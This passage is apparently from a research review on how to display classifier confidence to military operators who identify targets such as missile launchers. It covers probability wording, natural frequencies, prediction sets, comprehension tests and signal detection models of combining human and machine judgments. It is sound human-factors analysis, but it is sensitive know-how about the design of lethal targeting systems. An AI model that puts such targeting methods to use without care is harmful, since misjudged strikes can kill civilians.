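| Set of labels | "Launcher or lorry" | Which label is more probable |
| Flickering label | "Launcher" in about 15 frames of 100 | The exact figure, unless the operator watches for a long time |

### Words and numerical ranges

The table's term, "very unlikely", follows the US intelligence standard for probabilities from 5% to 20%. It is accurate but could be a poor choice for this screen, because the alert has just raised the chance of a launcher from 1% to 15%, and an operator could easily take "very unlikely" as a reason to move on. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the opposite.

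Organisations also define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% in NATO's intelligence procedures but 66–100% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that one person uses "likely" fairly consistently, but that two people may mean quite different things by it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that readers of the IPCC's terms underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

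Publishing a table of definitions does little to solve this. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. The others could also open a table of official ranges, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets beside it. Participants then gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range:

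overlap = width shared by the two ranges / width from the lowest to the highest limit.

The score is the overlap between a reader's range and the official range, divided by the total span the two cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, for a score of 53%. The average score was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a table or in hover text did not substantially improve scores.

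A likely reason is that people do not look for hidden information. In a pilot of the study, only 4 of 12 people noticed the hover text, and Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which participants opened a linked table only one time in eight. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), a military study, compared two ways of showing uncertainty about target identities on a tactical map. One printed the uncertainty in a label beside the target, and the other showed it when the user hovered over a dot. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points and tested what users knew about the situation. Users did better with the labels, although the sample was small and the study covered only these two designs. A busy operator will probably hover less often than a volunteer in a quiet room, so the figure should stay in view.

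A word may add little to a numerical range. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested NATO's scheme on 1,202 people. Agreement with the scheme was better when people saw numerical ranges, with or without words, than when they saw only words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests that organisations could drop the words, so that analysts could use a range to show their own uncertainty instead of a fixed definition. On our road, where planners may know only that prevalence is between 0.5% and 2%, the screen could then show "8–27%".

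If a service insists on expressing probabilities in words, it can at least define them to match ordinary use. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such definitions from the numbers people attached to each phrase. People understood the resulting terms better than the official US and British ones.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals read about proposed actions with the chances given in either words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more receptive to gathering further information. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer estimators. A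 common objection to numbers is that they look more precise than the evidence behind them and could make commanders rash. These results suggest that the objection applies more to asking operators to enter their own percentages than to showing them a well-tested one.

### Percentages and counts

Researchers have studied counts more than any other format, usually through word problems like the one about the flagged vehicle. A percentage version gives the prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate. A count version gives the same facts as numbers of vehicles: the system flags 90 of the 100 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Researchers call these counts natural frequencies. The reader only has to divide 90 by 90 + 495 to find the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher, because the counts already include the prevalence.

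McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. For an early report, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), they searched three scientific databases, asked other researchers for unpublished work, and analysed 90 effects from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) report the results of the final 2017 version in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. On average, about 4% of people solved the percentage problems and 24% solved the count problems. Diagrams and other visual aids raised these shares to 26% and 47%, respectively.

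Counts clearly help, but most people still get the answer wrong, even with a diagram. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) asked participants to write down their working. Many of those who received counts turned them back into percentages, which made the arithmetic harder. The researchers suspect this habit comes from school, where pupils mostly learn to calculate with percentages. Even simple sums are an obstacle for some people, and success drops sharply when a problem needs more than one arithmetical step, according to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*.

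These experiments tested whether people could calculate the predictive value from its parts. A screen that shows "15 of 100 such alerts" or "15%" already gives operators that value, so the experiments do not show that the first format is better. McDowell and Jacobs found that counts had a smaller advantage in shorter versions of the problem, which supply some of the combined figures. The advantage may be smaller still when a display requires no calculation.

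The phrase "such alerts" may be more useful than the count, because it names the group that the figure describes. The label could be more specific, such as "15 of 100 alerts on this road in daylight". A percentage can give the same information if the designers name the group next to it.

Counts also have a drawback. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that when the data and the question referred to different numbers of cases, people did better if asked for a probability than for a count. An operator who has read "15 of 100" and must estimate how many of tonight's 585 alerts are real faces this kind of mismatch. Designers could reasonably show both forms and use the comprehension test to judge whether the extra text is worth the space.

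### Bands, label sets and flickering displays

Coloured bands are quick to read and suit tasks where the operator only has to decide what to look at first. However, if amber ends at 70%, vehicles at 69% and 71% look different, while those at 71% and 99% look the same. Standard military map symbols also already use red for hostile and yellow for unknown, so an operator might take a yellow border meaning "medium confidence" to mean that nobody has identified the vehicle.

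The most relevant experiments tested graded alarms, in which, for example, "warning" marks a more probable target than "caution". Du and colleagues report in their review that people generally trusted and followed the higher grade more. This shows that people understood the order of the grades, but not that they knew how often each one is right, such as one time in five for a caution. Graphics do not always help. In one study that Du and colleagues cite, rings around simulated sonar returns showed how probable a target was, but they did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

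A set of possible labels expresses doubt by listing more than one answer. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate, for example 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take labelled images that the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each image, calculate 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. A large value means that the classifier did badly.
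3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new image, list every label for which 1 minus the score is 0.75 or less, which means every label that scores at least 0.25.

An image that scores 0.55 for launcher, 0.35 for lorry and 0.10 for bus produces the set "launcher or lorry". An image that scores 0.82 for launcher and 0.14 for lorry produces "launcher" alone. That single label looks certain, although the method gives no guarantee for this image.

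The 90% rate is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new images resemble the calibration images. If 1% of the vehicles on a road are launchers, the sets could omit the right label for every launcher and still contain the right label for 99% of vehicles. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off for each category, if they have enough labelled launchers. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with displays of the top one or top few labels. The sets were no better on easy images, and sometimes worse. They helped people most with images unlike the training data, particularly when the sets were small.

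Flickering displays are based on hypothetical outcome plots, which show uncertainty as a series of animated frames, each one a possible outcome. If the probability of a launcher is 15%, the label would read "launcher" in about 15 frames of every 100 and "lorry" in the rest. Viewers can see how often each outcome occurs without knowing statistics. But the display takes time to read, and an operator who glances at only ten frames has about a 20% chance of never seeing "launcher".

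In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tried a related idea with US soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to identify it as friend or enemy by its camouflage, which sometimes blended two patterns. Soldiers also watched nearby windows for a civilian. In one block of trials, they saw only a box around the figure. The other blocks added either a bar or a row of ten dots above the box, showing a threat estimate that changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 36 soldiers and excluded the rest, mostly for drowsiness, discomfort or poor data.

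Neither display had much effect on the overall error rate, but they did seem to change how careful soldiers were about calling a figure an enemy. When the camouflage was unmixed and only the box was visible, soldiers were more careful about calling a figure an enemy than about calling it a friend. At the longer distance, about 18% of their "enemy" calls and 38% of their "friendly" calls were wrong. With the ten dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust the display more when they cannot see well.

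If this result is real, it is worrying, because a wrong "enemy" call can kill a comrade. But the estimates are uncertain, with a plausible range of 6% to 34% for the 18% figure and 20% to 47% for the 33% figure. The study also had no display with a steady number, so it cannot show whether the movement caused the change. The researchers did not ask soldiers what probability they thought the bar or dots represented, so misreading could also explain the result.

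### Confidence in a language model's sentences

A summary such as "Three launchers moved north overnight" gives no probability, so the operator has to judge its reliability from the wording. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence and with its accuracy. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to fit the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

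The wording of doubt also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with its answers less often and were correct more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

Both studies suggest that operators will believe too much of a summary that expresses no doubt. But adding "probably" helps only if it marks the claims that are actually doubtful, and models' stated confidence is unevenly calibrated. For military summaries, it seems safer to have ordinary software insert the classifier's corrected figure after each claim. A summary would then read "Three possible launchers moved north overnight", with a separate probability for each vehicle, and testers could ask operators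 about each number as they would with any other display.

### What training can add

Some operators will have to use figures that nobody has converted for them, such as when a drone moves to an unfamiliar road. Mandel tested whether a short lesson could prepare intelligence analysts for this. In his study, 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence solved eight problems, took a tutorial on drawing a tree of counts, and then solved eight more problems of the same difficulty. The tutorial taught them to start with a whole population, split it by category, split each category by test result, and then pick out the groups that the question was about.

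For each problem, the trainees estimated the probability that a person belonged to group A and the probability that the same person belonged to group B. These two answers should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 91% before the lesson and 99% afterwards. Mandel excluded three people who had mostly answered "50%", and among the remaining trainees, the share whose answers added up to 100% on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. The share who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

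The improvement is encouraging but limited, because two answers can add up to 100% and both be wrong. The trainees took the second test immediately after the lesson, and no comparison group repeated the problems without instruction, so practice may explain part of the gain. The problems also always used two equally common groups, so the results do not show whether the analysts could judge probabilities correctly on a road where launchers are rare.

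*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out from percentages how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to convert the percentages into counts, 87% could.

How long such skills last depends on how they are taught. Fenwick and colleagues review an experiment in which some people learned to put percentages into Bayes' rule and others learned to draw grids or trees of counts. Afterwards, about 60% of the first group and 75–90% of the second could solve problems. Five weeks later, the first group had fallen to around 20%, while the second had kept its skill. When the researchers offered a reward for good results, however, people who had learned the rule stayed at about 70%, partly because some had reviewed the material. In another study, two months after a one-hour class, 47%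 of medical students who had learned to draw trees gave correct answers, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

Prior education also affects how well a lesson works. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, those already better at mathematics gained more from the courses. A Korean study found that students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it than with trees. A service that trains both infantry soldiers and engineers may therefore need more than one lesson. Eichler and Thompson, who worked with US government software, write that users often receive a highly technical manual but little teaching about how the software works.

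### Writing and scoring a comprehension test

A comprehension test should use the real display and ask about things the operator will need to know. For our road, with a screen that shows "15 of 100 such alerts are launchers", it might include these questions:

1. Of 100 alerts like this one, about how many are launchers? (15)
2. Of 1,000 vehicles without an alert, about how many are launchers? (1)
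3. The drone moves to a road where 2,000 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. Out of 100 alerts there, will more, fewer or the same number be right? (More, about 82)
4. The screen shows 53% beside one vehicle. How often is the system right about all vehicles? (This figure alone does not tell you.)
5. What is 53% the probability of: that the vehicle is a launcher, that a strike would destroy it, or that a strike would be lawful? (That it is a launcher)

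Nearly everyone should get the first question right, because it only requires reading the screen. The third is harder and probably more important, because the operator has to realise that a familiar figure no longer applies.

Other questions can reveal why an operator goes wrong, if the testers choose the numbers carefully. The original problem is poor for this purpose because two different misreadings give similar answers, 90% and 95%. A better question uses a weak classifier that flags 30% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles, on a road where 50 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The classifier flags 15 launchers and 95 other vehicles, and the operator is asked what share of its alerts are right.

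| Answer | Probable reasoning |
|---|---|
| 14% | Correct: 15 of 110 |
| 30% | Takes the hit rate for the predictive value |
| 75% | Neglects prevalence and treats launchers as equally common |
| 87% | Gives the system's overall accuracy |

If many operators answer 30%, the designers should remove the hit rate from the briefing or explain it better. If many answer 75%, the designers should make prevalence more prominent on the display.

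Before the test, the testers should decide how close an answer must be to the correct value, for instance 10 to 20 when the correct answer is 15. They should then report the share of operators whose answers fall within that range. The average answer can mislead, because if half the operators answer 0 and half answer 30, the average is 15 even though nobody has understood the display. If the display uses words instead of numbers, the testers can score answers with the overlap measure from Wintle and colleagues, using the service's official range as the correct answer.

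Mandel's study suggests two further precautions. People who do not know an answer often write 50%, so the test needs a "don't know" option. Asking for the probabilities of both "launcher" and "not a launcher" is a useful check on consistency, but the two questions should be well apart, since people find it easier to make their answers add up to 100% when one question directly follows the other.

The number of operators tested limits how precisely a study can estimate the pass rate. If 57 of 60 pass, the observed rate is 95%, but the true rate among similar operators could plausibly be between 86% and 99%.

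A single test on the day of training measures short-term memory as well as understanding. The same operators should take another version weeks later, with new numbers and no refresher. The training studies used intervals of five weeks and two months, which are sensible starting points. Half the operators should take version A first and half version B, so that a difference in difficulty is not mistaken for forgetting. If the service wants to know whether its course caused an improvement, it needs a comparison group that takes both tests without the course.

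Questionnaires about how clear or trustworthy a display seems cannot replace these checks. Wintle and colleagues note that many organisations prefer words to numbers, yet words alone produced the worst agreement in their experiment. In the study by Du and colleagues, the three groups reported similar trust in the weaker detector, between 53 and 59 out of 100. The group shown hit rates gave the highest rating but left the fewest silent rounds unchecked, so a designer who relied on the trust ratings would have chosen the worst of the three displays.

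## Testing whether operators give the output the right weight

To judge whether operators who understand an output also give it the right weight, testers need to know how well operators could perform if they perfectly combined their own evidence with the machine's. Testers can calculate this using signal detection theory, which also supplies d′ and the response criterion.

### The best joint result

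Suppose an operator working alone has a d′ of 1.5 and the machine has a d′ of 2.0. If half the vehicles are launchers and neither the operator nor the machine favours one answer, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ converts standard deviations on the normal curve back into a proportion. The operator is right 77% of the time and the machine 84%.

The theory treats each impression of a vehicle as a number x from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for launchers lies d′ higher than the curve for other vehicles. Measured from the midpoint between the curves, an impression of x is worth d′ · x in log-odds. When the operator's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the log-odds simply add:

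joint evidence = 1.5 · x(operator) + 2.0 · x(machine).

On average this sum is 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 higher for launchers than for other vehicles, and its standard deviation is √6.25, or 2.5. Dividing the first number by the second gives the joint discriminability:

joint d′ = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5.

That corresponds to 89% correct. No way of combining the two can do better on average, so testers can compare a real operator's score with 89%.

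The ceiling is lower when the operator and the machine tend to be wrong about the same vehicles, as they may be if both are looking at one dark image. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the same model gives

joint d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²)],

where d₁ is the operator's d′ and d₂ the machine's.

| Correlation between errors | Best joint d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% |
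| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 2.08 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% |

When the correlation between the operator's errors and the machine's is 0.75, the operator adds nothing to the machine, however carefully he or she looks. A service that finds its operators no better than the classifier should therefore measure this correlation before it blames them. Testers can ask operators to rate a set of images without the machine and compare those ratings with the machine's scores. They should make the comparison separately for launchers and for other vehicles, because the operators and the machine will both tend to rate launchers higher even if their errors are unrelated.

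### Moving the criterion after an alert

Many systems show only an alert or nothing. The operator then has no score to add to an impression, but can still use the alert by demanding less evidence before saying "launcher", and more when there is no alert. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the size of the ideal shift when both kinds of error are equally bad:

c* = ln(odds against a launcher, given the alert or silence) / d′ of the operator.

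Here c* is the distance of the best criterion from the neutral point, in standard deviations. A negative value means being readier to say "launcher", and a positive value means being more cautious about saying it.

If a machine has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and launchers and other vehicles are equally common, 84% of its alerts are right. The odds against a launcher after an alert are then about 0.19 to 1, so an operator with a d′ of 1.5 should move the criterion to −1.1 after an alert and to +1.1 when there is none. An operator who does this perfectly will be right 87% of the time. Displaying a score, which is more specific than an alert, could raise this to roughly 89%.

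On the road where only 1% of vehicles are launchers, the odds against a launcher are still 5.5 to 1 after an alert from the earlier classifier, so the best criterion is still cautious, at +1.1. When the classifier gives no alert, the best criterion rises to +4.6, and almost nothing the operator sees should be enough to call a vehicle a launcher.

The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If destroying a lorry with its driver is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, the odds against a launcher in the formula must be multiplied by ten. In the case with equal numbers, this moves the best criterion after an alert from −1.1 to +0.4. Someone has to settle that ratio before anyone can say that an operator is too cautious, and the testers should not settle it alone.

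### Estimating d′ and the criterion from a study

The basic design has two parts. Operators judge one set of cases alone and another, equally difficult set with the machine. Testers know the right answers, and count hits and false alarms separately for cases with and without an alert. The criterion follows from the same two rates as d′:

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here are invented results for one operator, who has a d′ of 1.5 when working alone and who judged 200 launchers and 200 other vehicles with the machine's help.

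| | Launchers called "launcher" | Other vehicles called "launcher" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an alert | 152 of 168 | 14 of 32 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| After silence | 18 of 32 | 17 of 168 | 1.4 | +0.6 |

The operator saw the vehicles about as well as before, since d′ within each row is close to 1.5. The criterion moved in the right direction both times, but only about half as far as it should have. Over all 400 cases, the hit rate is 85% and the false-alarm rate is about 16%, for a joint d′ of 2.05. Ideal use of the same alerts would have produced 2.27.

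A more trusting operator and a more suspicious one could both have reached 2.05, so designers need the two criteria as well as the overall figure to see what to fix. If both criteria are too close to zero, the operator underuses the machine, and if both are too far from zero, the operator has more or less stopped looking for themselves.

The precision of the estimates depends on how often the machine errs in the test. In the example it raised only 32 false alerts, and 14 acceptances out of 32 are compatible with a true acceptance rate between 28% and 61%. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, avoided this by adding half a case to each count.

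### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley asked students to judge whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. The students did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, a d′ of 3. The researchers told them this figure, and after every trial the screen showed whether their answer was right. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence as a number, such as "Orange 2.14".

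Across the three experiments, the aid raised the students' d′ by an average of 0.54, but ideal weighting would have raised it one point further. With the aid, their hit rate was about 90% and their false-alarm rate was 8–10%. Copying the aid every time would have given 93% and 7%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the students with seven possible strategies. The middle column shows each strategy's result for our operator at 1.5 and machine at 2.0, with independent errors. The last column gives the d′ each strategy would have produced in the experiments minus the d′ the students reached.

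| Strategy | Joint d′ for our pair | Difference from the students |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each source by its d′ | 2.50 | +1.00 |
| Give both sources equal weight | 2.47 | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion ideally after each yes or no | 2.27 | +0.69 |
| Say "target" if either source does | 2.19 | +0.46 |
| Let the better source decide everything | 2.00 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the machine as often as it is right on average | 1.91 | +0.11 |
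| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 1.74 | −0.27 |

Equal weighting is nearly as good as ideal weighting, so the students did not need to know precisely how much better the aid was. They performed about as well as people who settle disagreements by a weighted lottery. But they cannot have used that exact lottery, because it would have shifted their criterion much further towards the aid's answer.

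Two other explanations fit the data about equally well. The first is that the students had a sluggish criterion, which they moved only to about −0.5 or +0.6 after the aid's answer, when the ideal was about −1.2 or +1.2. The second is that each student deferred to the aid at a personal rate, and these rates ranged from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first because it would be odd for people to have no common tendency. A military study could test which is right, because an operator with a sluggish criterion sensibly overrules the machine mostly when the image is clear, while one who defers at a fixed rate overrules it just as often when the image is blurred.

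The strength numbers made no difference. Students who saw them gained 0.48 and 0.58 in d′, and those who saw only the colour gained 0.55. This may have been because the students were told only that "higher is better", not what a value such as 2.14 meant. But Bartlett and McCarley later tested likelihood ratios, such as 39:1, and percentages in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, and these did not improve performance either.

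Better aids may widen the gap between operators' performance and the ideal. *Leaving money on the table* describes an experiment with 127 people in which performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which a service would most want help. In a related experiment, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley) found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) points out that people look more efficient with poor aids mainly because the best use of a poor aid is to ignore it. A contractor could therefore report that operators make "near-optimal use" of a system that is hardly worth having. Testers should report the joint d′ alongside any such efficiency figure.

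The finding extends beyond coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people who compared faces with a machine's help again came closest to the least efficient strategies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the combination tended to bring gains when people alone outperformed the AI.

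These results count against assuming that a human check adds accuracy, but they don't prove that a service would do better without the operator. The aid in the dot experiments had a fixed reliability that the students knew. A classifier on new terrain, or one facing decoys, may have a d′ far below its test result, and the operator may be the only person in a position to notice. To find out whether a human check helps, a study needs to measure the accuracy of the operator alone, the machine alone, and the two together on equally difficult cases.

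### Friend or foe

Combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies before firing, is the nearest military equivalent. In one kind of system, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer is good evidence that the target is a friend. Silence is ambiguous because the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. How readily a soldier should fire after silence depends on how often such targets are enemies.

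*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) examined two errors in using such aids, accepting bad advice and neglecting good advice. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people how reliable a simulated system was would change their reliance on it, as measured by the response criterion. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the reliability information into the system's display. According to Bartlett and McCarley, both later studies fit the sluggish pattern, in which people move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Disclosing reliability is therefore worthwhile, but a service cannot assume that a briefing will produce the full adjustment.

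People also shift their criterion when the targets change but the machine stays the same. In Bryant and Smith's *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), participants played an infantry soldier in a simulation and were to shoot only at enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, equipment, behaviour and the result of an identification system. In some blocks, one of the visual or behavioural features was unreliable. Discriminability stayed about the same, but participants became slightly readier to shoot when the unreliable feature belonged to enemies and much more reluctant when it belonged to friends.

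That asymmetry might look like a bias if only accuracy matters, but it could equally reflect a reasonable belief that shooting a comrade is worse than letting an enemy pass. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and no experiment can unless participants know beforehand how much each error counts.

Studies with live firing are rarer. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the system's reliability affected the results. Because it tested only twelve people, the study is more useful as a model of a realistic test than as a source of numbers for planners.

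### Does displayed confidence improve decisions?

The best recent evidence on a military-style task comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. On each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a confidence rating for the recommendation. The researchers had told them that "highly" confident meant 90% and "somewhat" confident meant 60%.

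Showing the software's confidence had no overall effect on any measure, including accuracy, speed, trust and workload. But the students did use it, taking longer and rejecting more of the software's advice, both wrong and correct, when it was only "somewhat" confident. They became less willing to accept advice (a shift in criterion) but no better at telling correct advice from wrong (discriminability).

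This result may be weaker evidence against displaying confidence than it first seems. Even at 60%, the recommendation was more likely right than wrong, so a student with no other information should have accepted it every time, whatever confidence level the screen showed. The words could help only by indicating how much contrary evidence students should require before rejecting a recommendation. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5 in telling correct advice from incorrect advice, ideal use of the two levels would raise accuracy from about 82.5% to 84.7%, a gain that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

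In a study the same paper reviews, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had pilots use a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by always rejecting it. Many did, which meant they also rejected it when it was right.

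A displayed confidence is therefore most useful when it changes what the operator should do. If every alert on a road has a confidence between 85% and 95%, and the operator would act on any of them, displaying the confidence will change few decisions. Planners can check for this before running any experiment, using the classifier's scores and the agreed severity of each type of error.

The second factor in the vehicle study was transparency, meaning here that the display showed how the software had reached its recommendation. In the fuller version, bar graphs showed each vehicle's calculated scores and the conditions, such as rain, that the software had taken into account. A missing symbol showed that the software had overlooked something. With this display, students were better at telling right advice from wrong, decided faster and reported less workload.

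The details are less encouraging for targeting, however. With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice only about as often as before. They also became more willing to agree overall. An average improvement in d′ would look good in a test report, even though students were still approving wrong recommendations at about the same rate, which is the error that worries critics of these systems.

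The students in the experiment had only one task. The researchers suggest that confidence information might help more when operators have other tasks and less time to check, because some earlier experiments with graded alarms found benefits under those conditions.

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, showed 74 people 160 images labelled by a real classifier, half of them cropped and blurred. Each participant used one plain screen and three that showed the classifier's confidence as a bar graph, a percentage or a coloured symbol. Participants generally preferred the screens that showed confidence, but these did not improve their trust in the classifier, which depended mostly on whether its labels were right.

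### When a calibrated number is not enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated number can itself prevent a sensible operator from making the best decisions. The fault may therefore not lie only with people who give good numbers too little weight, as it has seemed to so far.

The argument starts from a definition of "sensible". Suppose an operator calls a vehicle a launcher when she is fairly confident and the machine shows 40%. If the machine shows 60% and nothing else changes, she should still call it a launcher. A decision rule is monotone if more confidence, from either the operator or the machine, never turns a yes into a no.

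If a classifier is calibrated, 60% of all the vehicles it marks 60% are launchers, but the share may differ among those about which the operator is also confident. In a hypothetical case, an enemy has placed good decoys on a road and hidden many real launchers under netting. The decoys fool both the operator and the classifier, while the netting fools mainly the operator. The table gives the number of launchers among 100 vehicles of each kind.

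| | Operator doubtful | Operator confident |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shows 40% | 5 | 75 |
| Machine shows 60% | 85 | 35 |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, with launchers making up 80 of the 200 vehicles it rates at 40% and 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The operator's confidence is informative too, since 55% of the vehicles she is confident about are launchers, compared with 45% of the others. The best policy is to answer "launcher" when the machine gives 40% and she is confident (75 of 100 are launchers), or when it gives 60% and she is not confident (85 of 100). This gets 320 of the 400 vehicles right. But when she is confident, she must then answer "launcher" at 40% and "not a launcher" at 60%. A monotone rule rules this out, because a higher probability or greater confidence can never change the answer from "launcher" to "not a launcher". The best monotone rule is to answer "launcher"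 except when the machine gives 40% and she is not confident (5 of 100), which gets 290 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. It holds when the share of real targets never falls as the operator's confidence and the machine's confidence rise. They prove that, when it holds, some monotone rule is as good as any rule that uses the two confidence values. They measure failures by the largest fall between any two cells that should be in ascending order. In the table, the largest fall is from 85 to 35, which gives an alignment error of 0.50.

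#### How often would this happen?

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. They cannot occur if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, because more confidence from either one then always raises the odds of a target. The errors must be related in particular ways, and the correlation formula gives a similar case. With the operator at 1.5, the machine at 2.0 and a correlation above 0.75, the best weight for the operator's impression is negative. For a given machine score, a stronger impression is then a sign that something in the image has misled them both.

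The other assumption is that operators follow monotone rules. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who identified painting periods, sarcasm, cities and high earners with a classifier's help. On average, people raised their confidence more when the classifier's was higher, whatever they had thought at first, which supports the assumption. But none of them had special knowledge of when the classifier would fail. An analyst who knows about the decoys might well learn to distrust a vehicle that looks too perfect, and would then have good reason not to follow a monotone rule.

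The same data give the theory mixed support. Assisted people outperformed the classifier only in the city task, where alignment was best. But they almost matched it in the high-earner task, which had the largest alignment error (0.298), with an AUC of 79.9% against 80.0%. In the painting task they trailed it by almost five points although the error was only 0.058, so misalignment evidently isn't the main reason they fell short. The main reason could be that people gave good advice too little weight. That would hurt them more in the painting task, where the classifier was much better than unaided people, than in the high-earner task, where it was only slightly better.

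Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledged that comparisons between tasks could not establish the cause, and ran an experiment. They recruited 703 people for a card game, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. The player then saw a machine's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. The machine's confidence was calibrated for the three main groups. The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw.

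When players' first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the right one more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. That is a large effect, but part of it may come from the evidence players saw, because choosing different cards also changed what they themselves knew. The study compared only games with the same kind of first guess, which probably removes some of this problem.

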